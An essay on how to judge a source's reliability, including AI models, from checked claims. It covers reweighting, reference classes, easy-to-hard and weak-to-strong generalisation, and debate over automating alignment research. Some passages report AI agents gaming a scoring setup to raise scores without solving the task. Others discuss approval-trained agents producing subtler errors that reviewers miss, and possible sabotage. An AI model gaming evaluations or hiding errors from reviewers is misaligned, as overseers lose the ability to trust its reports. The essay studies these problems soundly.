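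The estimates are well above the rates among released defendants, as expected if judges tend to jail the people who pose the greatest risk. But the estimates depend on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the most lenient judges. With other plausible curves, they fell as low as 32% for white defendants and 39% for Black defendants. The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release. Random assignment is easier to test, and the researchers found that judges received similar mixes of cases.

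*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called *contraction*, which compares a score with human judges without estimating the missing outcomes. The researcher starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, then removes those the score rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The outcomes of everyone who remains are known, so the researcher can compare their misconduct rate with that of the defendants the stricter judge released. The method requires the judges to have had similar cases, and it can't test the score at release rates above the lenient judge's.

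### Reweighting, and where it fails

If the checked claims differ from the rest in a known way, an auditor can often correct for it. Suppose she returns to the model with 400 easy claims and 600 hard ones. She checks 50 easy claims, of which 49 are right, and 10 hard ones, of which 7 are right. Her raw result is 56 out of 60, or 93%. But hard claims make up 60% of the pool and only a sixth of her sample, so she should weight the accuracy on each group by that group's share of the pool. The reweighted estimate is 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 70%, or 81%.

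Reweighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few claims. With seven of ten hard claims right, the true accuracy on hard claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and that uncertainty alone could put overall accuracy between 60% and 95%. The auditor would do better to spend her next hour on hard claims, since she already knows enough about the easy ones.

She also has to assume that the hard claims she checked resemble the ones she didn't. Pollsters make the same assumption when they weight respondents by age or education. The statistician Donald Rubin argued that it becomes more plausible as researchers record more background information, because that information is then more likely to capture any difference between the two groups. Dominitz and Manski reply that there is no general reason to believe this, and that adding information can make a true assumption false.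 They also quote Roderick Little, who often worked with Rubin, as saying that researchers usually can't test the assumption with the observed data. The auditor's assumption is most doubtful if she chose the ten hard claims because she could find answers to them. More categories would not help if the other 590 differ in that nobody has written their answers down.

Reweighting fails if some kinds of claim are never checked. The weight for each kind is its number in the pool divided by its number in the sample, so if the sample has no hard claims, the auditor would have to divide by zero. Statisticians call this a lack of *overlap*. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of defendants who are legally ineligible for bail. No judge can release them, so no one can observe how they would have behaved. The paper suggests using the experts'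 judgement to fill some of these gaps. That may be sensible if the experts are good, but it means trusting one source's unverifiable claims to assess another's.

Without overlap, an auditor can still extrapolate. If a source's accuracy falls steadily as questions get harder, she can extend the trend, as the researchers did with judges. They had to extend theirs by about 15 percentage points from the most lenient judges. An auditor who uses questions about last year's economy to judge forecasts for 2060 must extrapolate much further, with no data in between to show whether the trend continues.

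### Famous subjects and obscure ones

Language models are a good test case because most of their claims that people check are about well-known subjects. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models' factual knowledge correlated strongly with the subject's popularity. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly give the same answers to common factual questions, so these questions no longer distinguish the models well. The paper introduces a harder test of 1,094 questions about facts that appear in few places online.

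Recent data show that a model's record on famous subjects does not always make it look more reliable than it is. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured what two models know about 600 people, places and other subjects, grouped by how many statements each has in Wikidata, a free database. *Precision* is the share of a model's statements that are correct.

| Subjects | Share of all subjects | DeepSeek V3.2 precision | GPT-5.4 precision |
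|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure (under 20 statements) | 62% | 37% | 69% |
| Middling (20–49 statements) | 33% | 43% | 64% |
| Famous (50 or more statements) | 5% | 48% | 62% |

If every subject counts equally, DeepSeek's overall precision is about 40% and GPT-5.4's is about 67%. Checking only the famous subjects would overrate DeepSeek by eight points and underrate GPT-5.4 by five. GPT-5.4 was less precise on famous subjects, but it recalled a larger share of the known facts about them, 47% compared with 34% for obscure ones. Perhaps it generates fewer claims about obscure subjects and limits them to high-confidence ones. Because the two errors run in opposite directions, an auditor couldn't use one model's pattern to correct the other's record.

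Testers can deal with this by deliberately sampling obscure subjects. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting results separately for common and rare facts, because a single score hides failures on the rare ones. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* lists 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models for this purpose, sorted into three levels of popularity. This method works as long as someone has recorded the right answers.

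*LLMpedia* (2026) found that a model's claims were harder to verify on subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. The researchers had GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, write about a million encyclopaedia articles, then examined a random sample of 1,000. Wikipedia covers 567 of the subjects, and on those, 68.4% of the model's claims were true, 1.2% were false and 30.5% were unverifiable. For 311 of the other 433 subjects, the researchers found usable evidence elsewhere on the web. On those 311, 57.6% of claims were true, 0.6% were false and 41.8% were unverifiable.

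These figures don't establish the paper's conclusion that the model doesn't assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that the tests just can't check what it knows, though that conclusion could be true. Without assumptions, accuracy on the 311 subjects could be anywhere from 57.6% to 99.4%. Including the other 122 lowers the minimum to about 41%, if the articles contain similar numbers of claims.

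The unverifiable claims may also be less accurate than the rest. If a model invents a birthplace for a famous poet, dozens of pages will contradict it, and a checker will mark the claim false. If it invents one for an obscure poet, the checker will probably find no evidence either way and mark the claim unverifiable. The low rate of proven falsehoods on obscure subjects may therefore partly reflect how little anyone has written about them.

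## Which past claims should count when judging a new one?

Someone who has checked a fair sample of a source's claims still has to decide which of them to compare with a new one. Suppose a hospital has checked 2,000 of a language model's medical answers, and a pharmacist now asks the model what dose of a drug to give for a rare disease. Her question belongs to all four of these groups:

| Group of past answers | Checked | Correct | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
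|---|---|---|---|---|
| All medical answers | 2,000 | 1,840 | 92% | 91–93% |
| Drug doses | 200 | 170 | 85% | 79–90% |
| Rare diseases | 50 | 35 | 70% | 55–82% |
| Drug doses for rare diseases | 4 | 4 | 100% | 40–100% |

Each rate is correct for its group, but they can't all be the chance that this answer is right. This is the *reference class problem*. A reference class is the set of past claims whose success rate someone applies to a new claim. The English logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any case belongs to many such classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. His rule excludes the bottom row, which has only four answers, but it doesn't help the pharmacist choose between drug doses and rare diseases, because neither group contains the other.

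In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that all the main theories of probability face versions of this problem, though many philosophers saw it as a problem only for theories that define probability as a frequency. He includes the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief. A pharmacist who regards 85% as her own degree of confidence still needs a reason to base it on one group rather than another.

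*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only ten of whom paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians, and Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. Taken separately, these rates put the chance that Alfred paid at 1%, 90% or 67%, but together they show that he did. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven people who paid, but only ten did, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is. Real records seldom determine the answer like this, but several rates together can contain information that none of them has alone.

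Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks for anyone who makes many predictions. Suppose the hospital has two rules for predicting whether an answer is correct, and they disagree about 500 answers. On average, the first rule gives those answers an 85% chance of being correct, and the second gives them 70%. The 500 answers form a reference class, so the hospital can check how many are correct. If 360 of them (72%) are correct, the first rule needs correcting. The pharmacist could do the same by checking more answers about doses for rare diseases. This wouldn't tell her whether a particular answer is right, and it wouldn't work if nobody could check the answers the rules disagree about.

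### Combining narrow and broad classes

Statisticians often avoid choosing a single class. With *partial pooling*, they estimate the accuracy of a narrow class partly from its own cases and partly from similar classes, and they give its own cases more weight as these accumulate. They usually do this with a *hierarchical model*, which assumes that the accuracies of related classes are scattered around a common average. A simple version is:

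estimate = (correct answers in the class + k × average accuracy of similar classes) / (answers in the class + k)

Here k is the number of checked answers that the average is worth. The more accuracy varies across similar classes, the smaller k is. Suppose the pharmacist expects the model's accuracy on different kinds of question about rare diseases to vary around 70%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Then k is 20, and the four correct answers raise her estimate from 70% to (4 + 14)/24, or 75%. If the hospital had checked 100 such answers and found 90 correct, the estimate would be (90 + 14)/120, or 87%.

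The result depends on which classes she considers similar. Perhaps doses and rare diseases each cause separate errors. In the table, the odds of a correct answer are about half as high for doses as for medical answers in general, and about a fifth as high for rare diseases. If both effects apply to her question, she should start from 53% instead of 70%, and the four correct answers raise that only to 61%, which is lower than every rate in the table.

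If nobody has checked any claim in a class, the formula gives the average for similar classes. The estimate then depends entirely on the judgement that those classes are similar to this one.

### Accurate, or accurate when checked?

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a puzzle about such judgements. An object is "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones that nobody examines before 2100 are blue. The examined emeralds fit both descriptions equally well, so people must have some other reason to expect the rest to be green.

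A more realistic version of the puzzle involves sources. Checking can't show whether a source is accurate in general or only when checked, so a hearer who starts with odds of nine to one in favour of general accuracy will still have those odds after a million checks.

Goodman pointed out that simplicity depends on the language, so it is a weak reason to choose "accurate" over "accurate when checked". People who grew up with "grue" and a matching word, "bleen", would need to mention a date to define "green". Goodman instead preferred words that people have long used in successful predictions. This favours "green" over "grue", but it helps less with sources, because people have also long predicted, often correctly, that others will behave better when someone is watching.

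Knowing how the source works is more useful. A mercury thermometer cannot detect whether anyone will check its reading against another instrument. It may still be wrong in extreme cold, where nobody has tested it, but the cold would cause the error, not the lack of a check. An accountant knows which figures the tax office can verify and may gain by treating the others differently. A hearer can therefore ask whether the source, or the process that shaped it, can tell which claims people check, and whether anything rewards it for doing better on those.

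### When is competence general?

A good record on one task is better evidence about another if both depend on the same ability. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluations of tasks from evaluations of abilities. Task evaluations estimate how well a model does a particular job, such as fixing software bugs. Ability evaluations use test questions to predict how well it will do on other tasks.

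To see how far such predictions can go, they collected answers from 65 language models to 109,564 questions covering 163 tasks. They used *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its basic form:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88% chance on one two units easier. Krumdick and colleagues gave each model a general ability and three specific ones. After 16 well-chosen answers from a new model, they could predict its scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with an average error of less than seven percentage points. With 128 answers, the error was still more than five points.

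These models' competence is therefore general enough for a few answers to help predict performance on many tasks. But the researchers already had marked answers from 55 other models on those 112 tasks, so they knew how hard each question was and which abilities it required. Nobody has such data for claims that can't be marked. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, though a preliminary analysis gave similar results for them.

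A model's score on a task may also be a poor guide to the question at hand. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, which is weakest in the middle of long spans. If spans of two and eight metres alternate, the average span is five metres. But people crossing spend 80% of their walk on the long spans, so the average span beneath them is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). A test that counts each span once therefore makes the bridge look safer than it is for the people crossing it. Doubling the number of pylons would halve every span, but people would still spend 80% of their walk on the longer ones.

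Experience with people can also mislead someone judging an AI. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues gave six chatbots a chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken. The chatbots averaged 76% and the students 71%, but the gap was much larger on some questions. On a question about the conservation of matter, the chatbots scored 98% and the students 48%. On a question about gas volumes that depended on a subtle point of wording, the chatbots scored 37% and the students 78%. Three of the chatbots were older models, and the newer ones did much better overall, so some of the weaknesses may have since disappeared.

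*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests one reason for such differences. A student who gets a bad mark can notice the weakness and work harder to make up for it. The paper argues that current models lack much of this ability to monitor themselves, so people often badly misjudge how a model's performance on one task carries over to another.

### Experts outside their field

People can also be far less reliable on some subjects than their record on others would suggest. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne argues that we should doubt experts' reliability when they "trespass" by passing judgement in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit.

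Pauling's admirers could have grouped his claim with those of other great scientists, or with medical claims by people who aren't doctors. Asking which skills made the earlier claims right helps in choosing between the two groups. A statistician who has never studied cancer may be an excellent judge of whether a trial had enough patients but a poor judge of whether they received a sensible dose.

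Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. But they argue that an outsider also needs to know how and to whom to defer, which includes taking specialists' opinions and debates very seriously. A layperson can sometimes check part of this, for example by seeing whether the outsider answers the specialists' main objections.

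### How people generalise from an AI's answers

A chatbot answers questions in almost every field, so its users have to decide how much a right answer to one question tells them about its answers to others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked again about the first. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers then trained a small language model to predict when people would change it. The predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

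They also compared these predicted beliefs with the performance of eight language models. GPT-4 came closest to expectations when the simulated users were willing to rely on any answer they thought more likely right than wrong. When users required 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, though its score of 0.379 was only slightly below the best, 0.392. A more capable model can serve people worse if they misjudge its limits. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users might give the first model only arithmetic but trust the second with all of mathematics, including the single-variable problems it can't do.

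Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect an AI to struggle with the same problems humans do. The study used 414 school maths problems on which ChatGPT 3.5's success was unrelated to how many people got them wrong. Participants still expected the AI to do worse on problems humans find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. They also lost more confidence in the AI when it failed a problem humans find easy than when it failed a hard one.

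Such expectations can persist despite a lot of evidence. In a second experiment, participants repeatedly chose between a human and an AI for two sets of problems. Humans were better on the easy set, by 78% to 66%, and the AI was better on the hard set, by 66% to 23%. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants chose the AI for both sets when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

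Dreyfuss and Raux also showed about 900 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is useless but understandable, whereas advice on baby food is bizarre. Parents who saw the more bizarre errors were less willing to try the chatbot (39% against 49%), even though most of its answers were very useful.

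A newer experiment found less of this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool make one, three or five errors in ten attempts at drawing diagrams. They could then bid to use it on a task with a 50-cent reward. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. People who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who saw it fail on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a slight effect. Participants also saw the tasks roughly in order of difficulty, which may have made the pattern of errors easy to learn.

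Asking a model to explain itself may not help people predict its answers. In a small test with 28 people, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that GPT-4's explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how beliefs carry over between unrelated tasks. They gave 240 people a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after each of ten trials per task. Within a task, they changed their beliefs about half as much as a Bayesian would have. When they moved to a new task, each extra ten points of confidence in the assistant on the old task raised their starting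 estimate for the new one by three to four points.

Biswas and colleagues call this carryover a mistake and say rational users would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because the results of Krumdick and colleagues suggest that a model that does well on one task tends to do well on others. A user who pools her evidence should therefore carry some confidence over. Doing so misled people here because the researchers had fixed the three accuracies in advance.

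In a 2002 speech, the novelist Michael Crichton complained that newspaper readers make the opposite mistake. They find many errors in an article on a subject they know well, then turn the page and trust the foreign news as if they had forgotten. Under partial pooling, a reader should lower her trust in the foreign news by an amount that depends on what caused the errors. If one careless reporter wrote the bad article, she has learned little about the rest of the paper, but if the editors have stopped checking facts, the foreign news is probably no better.

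## Does accuracy on easy questions carry over to hard ones?

Easy answers usually take less work to check than hard ones, so a source's track record often consists mostly of easy questions. Someone who relies on that record for a hard question may be assuming either of two things. One is that training a model on easy problems with known answers also prepares it well for hard ones. The other is that people can predict a model's score on hard questions from its score on easy ones. The first can be true when the second is false. For example, a student may learn as much for a university exam from school exercises as from university ones, but still fail the exam.

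### Training on easy problems

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested the first claim. They showed Llama-2-70b, a language model from Meta, about ten solved examples and then gave it hard questions. In one comparison, the examples were high school science questions and the test consisted of college ones. They measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

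share recovered = (score after easy examples − score with no examples) / (score after hard examples − score with no examples)

If a model gets 40% of hard questions right with no examples, 50% after hard examples and 48% after easy ones, the easy examples produce 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do. Hase and colleagues found shares between 70% and 100% on four sets of questions. They think the model had already picked up the relevant knowledge from its original training, and that examples of any difficulty get it to use that knowledge.

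Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The share for general-knowledge trivia was 72%, give or take 93 points, compared with 96%, give or take 10 points, for school science.

The share recovered also doesn't measure how accurate the model is. On the hardest maths word problems, which take six to eleven steps, Llama-2-70b got only 24–28% right, whether its examples were easy, medium or hard. It got 56% right on the full set, about a sixth of which was hard, so it must have got roughly 62% of the other problems right. Easy training worked nearly as well as hard training, but accuracy on the other problems was a poor guide to accuracy on the hard ones, because it was more than twice as high.

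In a later study, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that easy training carries over less well. They sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels by applying item response theory, described in the previous section, to the answers of thousands of language models. They then trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and some models ended up worse than before training.

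The two studies disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade. Kordi and colleagues found that on most benchmarks such measures had little or no relation to difficulty for models, so the earlier study's "easy" and "hard" groups may have overlapped a lot in how difficult they were for models. But Hase and colleagues also saw some decline when the gap in difficulty was larger. On college science questions, the share recovered was 74% after eighth-grade examples and 57% after third-grade ones. Both studies used models much weaker than today's best.

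### When the teacher is weaker than the student

If people can't reliably mark hard answers, they may have to train a model on marks that are sometimes wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated this situation at OpenAI by using a weak model in place of the fallible human teacher. They trained the weak model on correct answers and had it answer new questions, mistakes included. Then they trained a much stronger model on those answers. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success was:

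gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. That was typical when GPT-4 learned language tasks from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. With the weakest teacher, the student recovered a median of only about 25% of the gap, but this rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers. When the student had to predict which of several chatbot replies people would prefer, it usually recovered only about 10%.

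Students that trained for too long began to copy their teachers' mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points, but the researchers could find that moment only by looking at the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through theoretical analysis. It finds that success depends heavily on the quality of the weak teacher and that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors.

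AI agents can now search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 work on a version of the problem with two small models. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. However, the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, so 97% may be too high.

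The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks and models. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on new tasks, and both worked for judging maths solutions, but only one worked for judging code. A method that had recovered 78% of the gap between the small models improved the score of Anthropic's publicly released model Claude Sonnet 4 by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect that they didn't adapt the method well enough.

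### Predicting a hard score from an easy one

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models on five kinds of task, including sums with up to 100 digits and science questions up to graduate level. Accuracy fell noticeably as the questions got harder for people, so accuracy on easy questions didn't fully carry over to hard ones. The models also made mistakes on very easy questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones, so success on hard questions didn't guarantee success on easy ones. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones are far more accurate.

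A hearer might do better by estimating how fast accuracy falls. Kordi and colleagues found that difficulty levels they had derived from older models also predicted where a newer family of models would do worse. *RELIC* (2025) tested whether models could tell if strings of words obeyed an invented grammar, and found that the same cases were hard for most models. But such predictions, like the forecasts of Krumdick and colleagues, require other models' graded answers to the hard questions.

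Without such answers, the easy record may contain almost no information about hard questions, because good models all score close to 100% on easy ones. Take two models with abilities of 4 and 6 in the basic formula of item response theory, with *a* equal to 1:

| Difficulty of question | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 4 | 50% | 88% |
| 6 | 12% | 50% |

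The weaker model has a 16% chance of answering 100 of the easiest questions without a mistake. Someone who saw it do so could easily mistake it for the stronger model, which is four times as accurate on the hardest questions. Checking 20 questions of difficulty 4 would usually distinguish the two models much better than checking 100 of the easiest.

Accuracy on easy questions doesn't always carry over to hard ones. *Frontier Learning* (2026) compared ways of training small language models to solve puzzles. Every method reached its ceiling on the easy levels. On the hard levels, the best method scored 47.2% and none of the others scored above 18.2%.

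A hearer could also ask the model which questions are hard for it. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. They recognised the hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings had little to do with how often they succeeded. Adding a misleading detail to a task lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and by the most on tasks that the models had rated as easy. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) asked models how hard reading and writing questions were for students. GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty, and the older GPT-4.1 gave the best predictions. As models improve, they may become worse at recognising what people find hard, though that is a different skill from predicting which questions they will get wrong themselves.

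### Accuracy on the line

Greater difficulty is one kind of *domain shift*, a difference between the questions on which someone tested a source and those on which people use it. A model may also face photos from a new camera or slides from a new hospital. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied such shifts with more than 3,000 models, most of which classified images. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. In most cases, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line once the researchers had rescaled the percentages:

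z(new accuracy) = a + b × z(familiar accuracy)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Suppose one model scores 84% on familiar photos and 69% on new ones, and another scores 98% and 93%. Both scores drop by half a unit of *z*. A third model that scores 93% on familiar photos should then score about 84% on the new ones. We can predict this without marking any of its answers to the new photos.

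Finding the line still required someone to mark the other models' answers to the unfamiliar questions, because it can't be worked out from scores on familiar questions alone. Models usually score much lower on the unfamiliar questions than on the familiar ones.

The pattern also has exceptions that are hard to predict. Adding artificial fog to a set of photos left the line almost perfect, but adding random noise weakened it. Models that looked for tumours in tissue samples were a more striking exception. Some were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals. At a new hospital, which prepared and photographed its samples differently, these models scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

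Machine-learning researchers call this problem *underspecification*. Many models can fit the training data and pass the usual test equally well, so the test can't show which of them will still work on data from elsewhere. One model might recognise the shape of tumour cells, while another relies partly on the colour of the dye. Testing both on a few dozen samples from a hospital that uses a different dye could reveal the difference, even if a thousand more samples from the hospitals that supplied the training data might not.

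The gap between two models' scores can widen even when the new questions only reword the old ones. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure, reliability across ten variants of each instruction. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 scored 96% for accuracy and 88% for reliability. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, scored 83% and 40%, so the gap between the two models grew from 13 points to 48.

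### Who marked the hard answers?

All of these experiments needed *ground truth*, meaning correct answers established independently of the source. Hase and colleagues used exam and trivia questions that people had already answered. They warn that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can reliably settle, such as unsolved scientific problems. Burns and colleagues withheld the correct answers from the student but used them to score it. The "hard" questions in these studies were therefore hard for a particular model, a child or a non-expert, but a person or program could still mark the answers.

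Marking is less reliable on hard questions because experts make more mistakes on them. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on both easy and hard questions, but the answer key is wrong for 1% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones. If the model never makes the same mistake as the key, it will score 89% on the easy questions and 77% on the hard ones, so its accuracy will seem to fall when it hasn't. This problem occurs in physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts mark answers again. They report broken evaluations, and that leading models have nearly reached the top of the main benchmarks.

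Agreement between models cannot replace an answer key, because their errors overlap, as they did for the AI checkers discussed earlier. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that the models answered almost all of the questions correctly, but models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest ones. The errors were concentrated in questions that required reasoning about probabilities or concerned science that was still changing.

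### Research that people cannot evaluate

The question matters most to people who want AI to take over research on AI safety. Much of this work is *alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer argued that if AI agents behave well on research tasks that people can check, that good behavior can extend to harder ones. People could then hand over the work gradually, with each generation of agents helping to establish that the next, slightly more capable one is safe.

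In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) reply that such a plan could go badly wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage it. They distinguish *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, from *fuzzy* ones, which have no clear criteria for success. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research is full of such tasks. For example, researchers can't safely test a possibly dangerous AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to run safer tests and judge how well the results apply to the real situation.

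Agents can learn the judgement needed to design honesty tests from human approval, but then they learn to produce tests that people approve of, whether or not the tests are good. Another option is to train them on a similar task that people can grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing new ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the skill has carried over unless they can evaluate the new tests.

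Clymer's argument and this reply are partly about different things. An agent's conduct is good if it tries to do the task properly and reports honestly on its work, and it is competent if it succeeds. Even if Clymer is right that good conduct carries over to hard tasks, the agents could still make honest mistakes that nobody notices. Careful, sincere scientists can be wrong too. Most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, and experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity later led the field to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to argue that science often corrects bad judgement by testing ideas repeatedly, but that this may not be possible if the first serious error leads a company to release a dangerous AI.

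Small steps don't remove the difficulty. If each generation's safety assessment has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are right is only 60%. People could improve those odds by catching mistakes before the next step, but they would again need to be able to recognise them.

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training on human approval concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to look. Suppose 10% of an agent's papers contain an obvious error and another 10% contain a subtle one. Reviewers reject 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, so they reject 10% of all papers, and 11% of those they accept are wrong. Further training then cuts obvious errors to 1% and leaves subtle ones at 10%. Reviewers now reject only 2% of papers, which makes the agent seem five times better, but 9% of the papers they accept are still wrong.

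In this example, the accepted research has still become slightly better. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI research could end up with more errors than human research, but a selection effect like this one isn't enough to show that. Training would have to make errors subtler as well as rarer. If half of the obvious errors it removed were replaced by subtle ones, about 13% of the accepted papers would be wrong.

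Their argument is stronger for combining results. Suppose a model passes ten experiments, each of which had an even chance of exposing it if it were dangerous. If the experiments are independent, a dangerous model had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing them all. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and that none of the experiments could have exposed the model. A dangerous model would then pass all ten about 10% of the time, so the evidence is roughly 100 times weaker than it looked. Reviewers who checked the experiments one by one could miss this problem, because each experiment could be flawless by its own standards.

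Some evidence suggests that errors on long tasks are not mainly systematic. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that as leading models spent longer reasoning and acting, a larger share of their error varied from one attempt to the next. As with panels of AI judges, repeating the work and taking the majority answer helps with errors that vary, but not with mistakes that recur every time. The study measured the mix of errors, however, so systematic errors could have become a smaller share without becoming rarer.

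The best recent evidence for Clymer's view comes from measurable problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. In all ten cases, the leading method also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. A varied set of checks therefore seems to be better evidence about unseen tasks than a narrow one. However, Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems for which benchmarks exist, and they contrast these with the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

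Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to study such tasks in cases where the right answer is known. Researchers could have non-experts use an AI to work on problems that only experts can judge, then have experts mark the results. Or they could give a model research problems that scientists solved after its training data ends, and check whether it reaches the right conclusions. If a model did well on the problems people could have marked at the time but badly on those that only later work settled, that would be strong evidence against Clymer's claim. Good results on both would support it, but only for problems that someone eventually solved.

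## What can be learned from claims that became checkable later?

Some esoteric claims become exoteric with time, meaning that a novice can check them and use them to judge an expert. Goldman's example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, in 2130. If someone's eclipse predictions keep coming true, a novice who kept a record of them can infer that the predictor has information and methods that most people lack. The novice doesn't need to know what the methods are or learn any astronomy.

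The argument also applies to repairs and cures. A car owner may not know why his engine won't start, but if a mechanic says that a new fuel pump will fix it, he can watch her fit one and then turn the key to see if she was right.

Goldman points out that such successes are unlikely to be luck when a question has many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time. A guesser is right half the time on yes-or-no questions. One correct answer to such a question therefore multiplies the odds that the person who gave it is an expert rather than a guesser by 1.6 (0.8/0.5). If the question has 1,000 equally likely answers, a correct one multiplies the odds by 800 (0.8/0.001).

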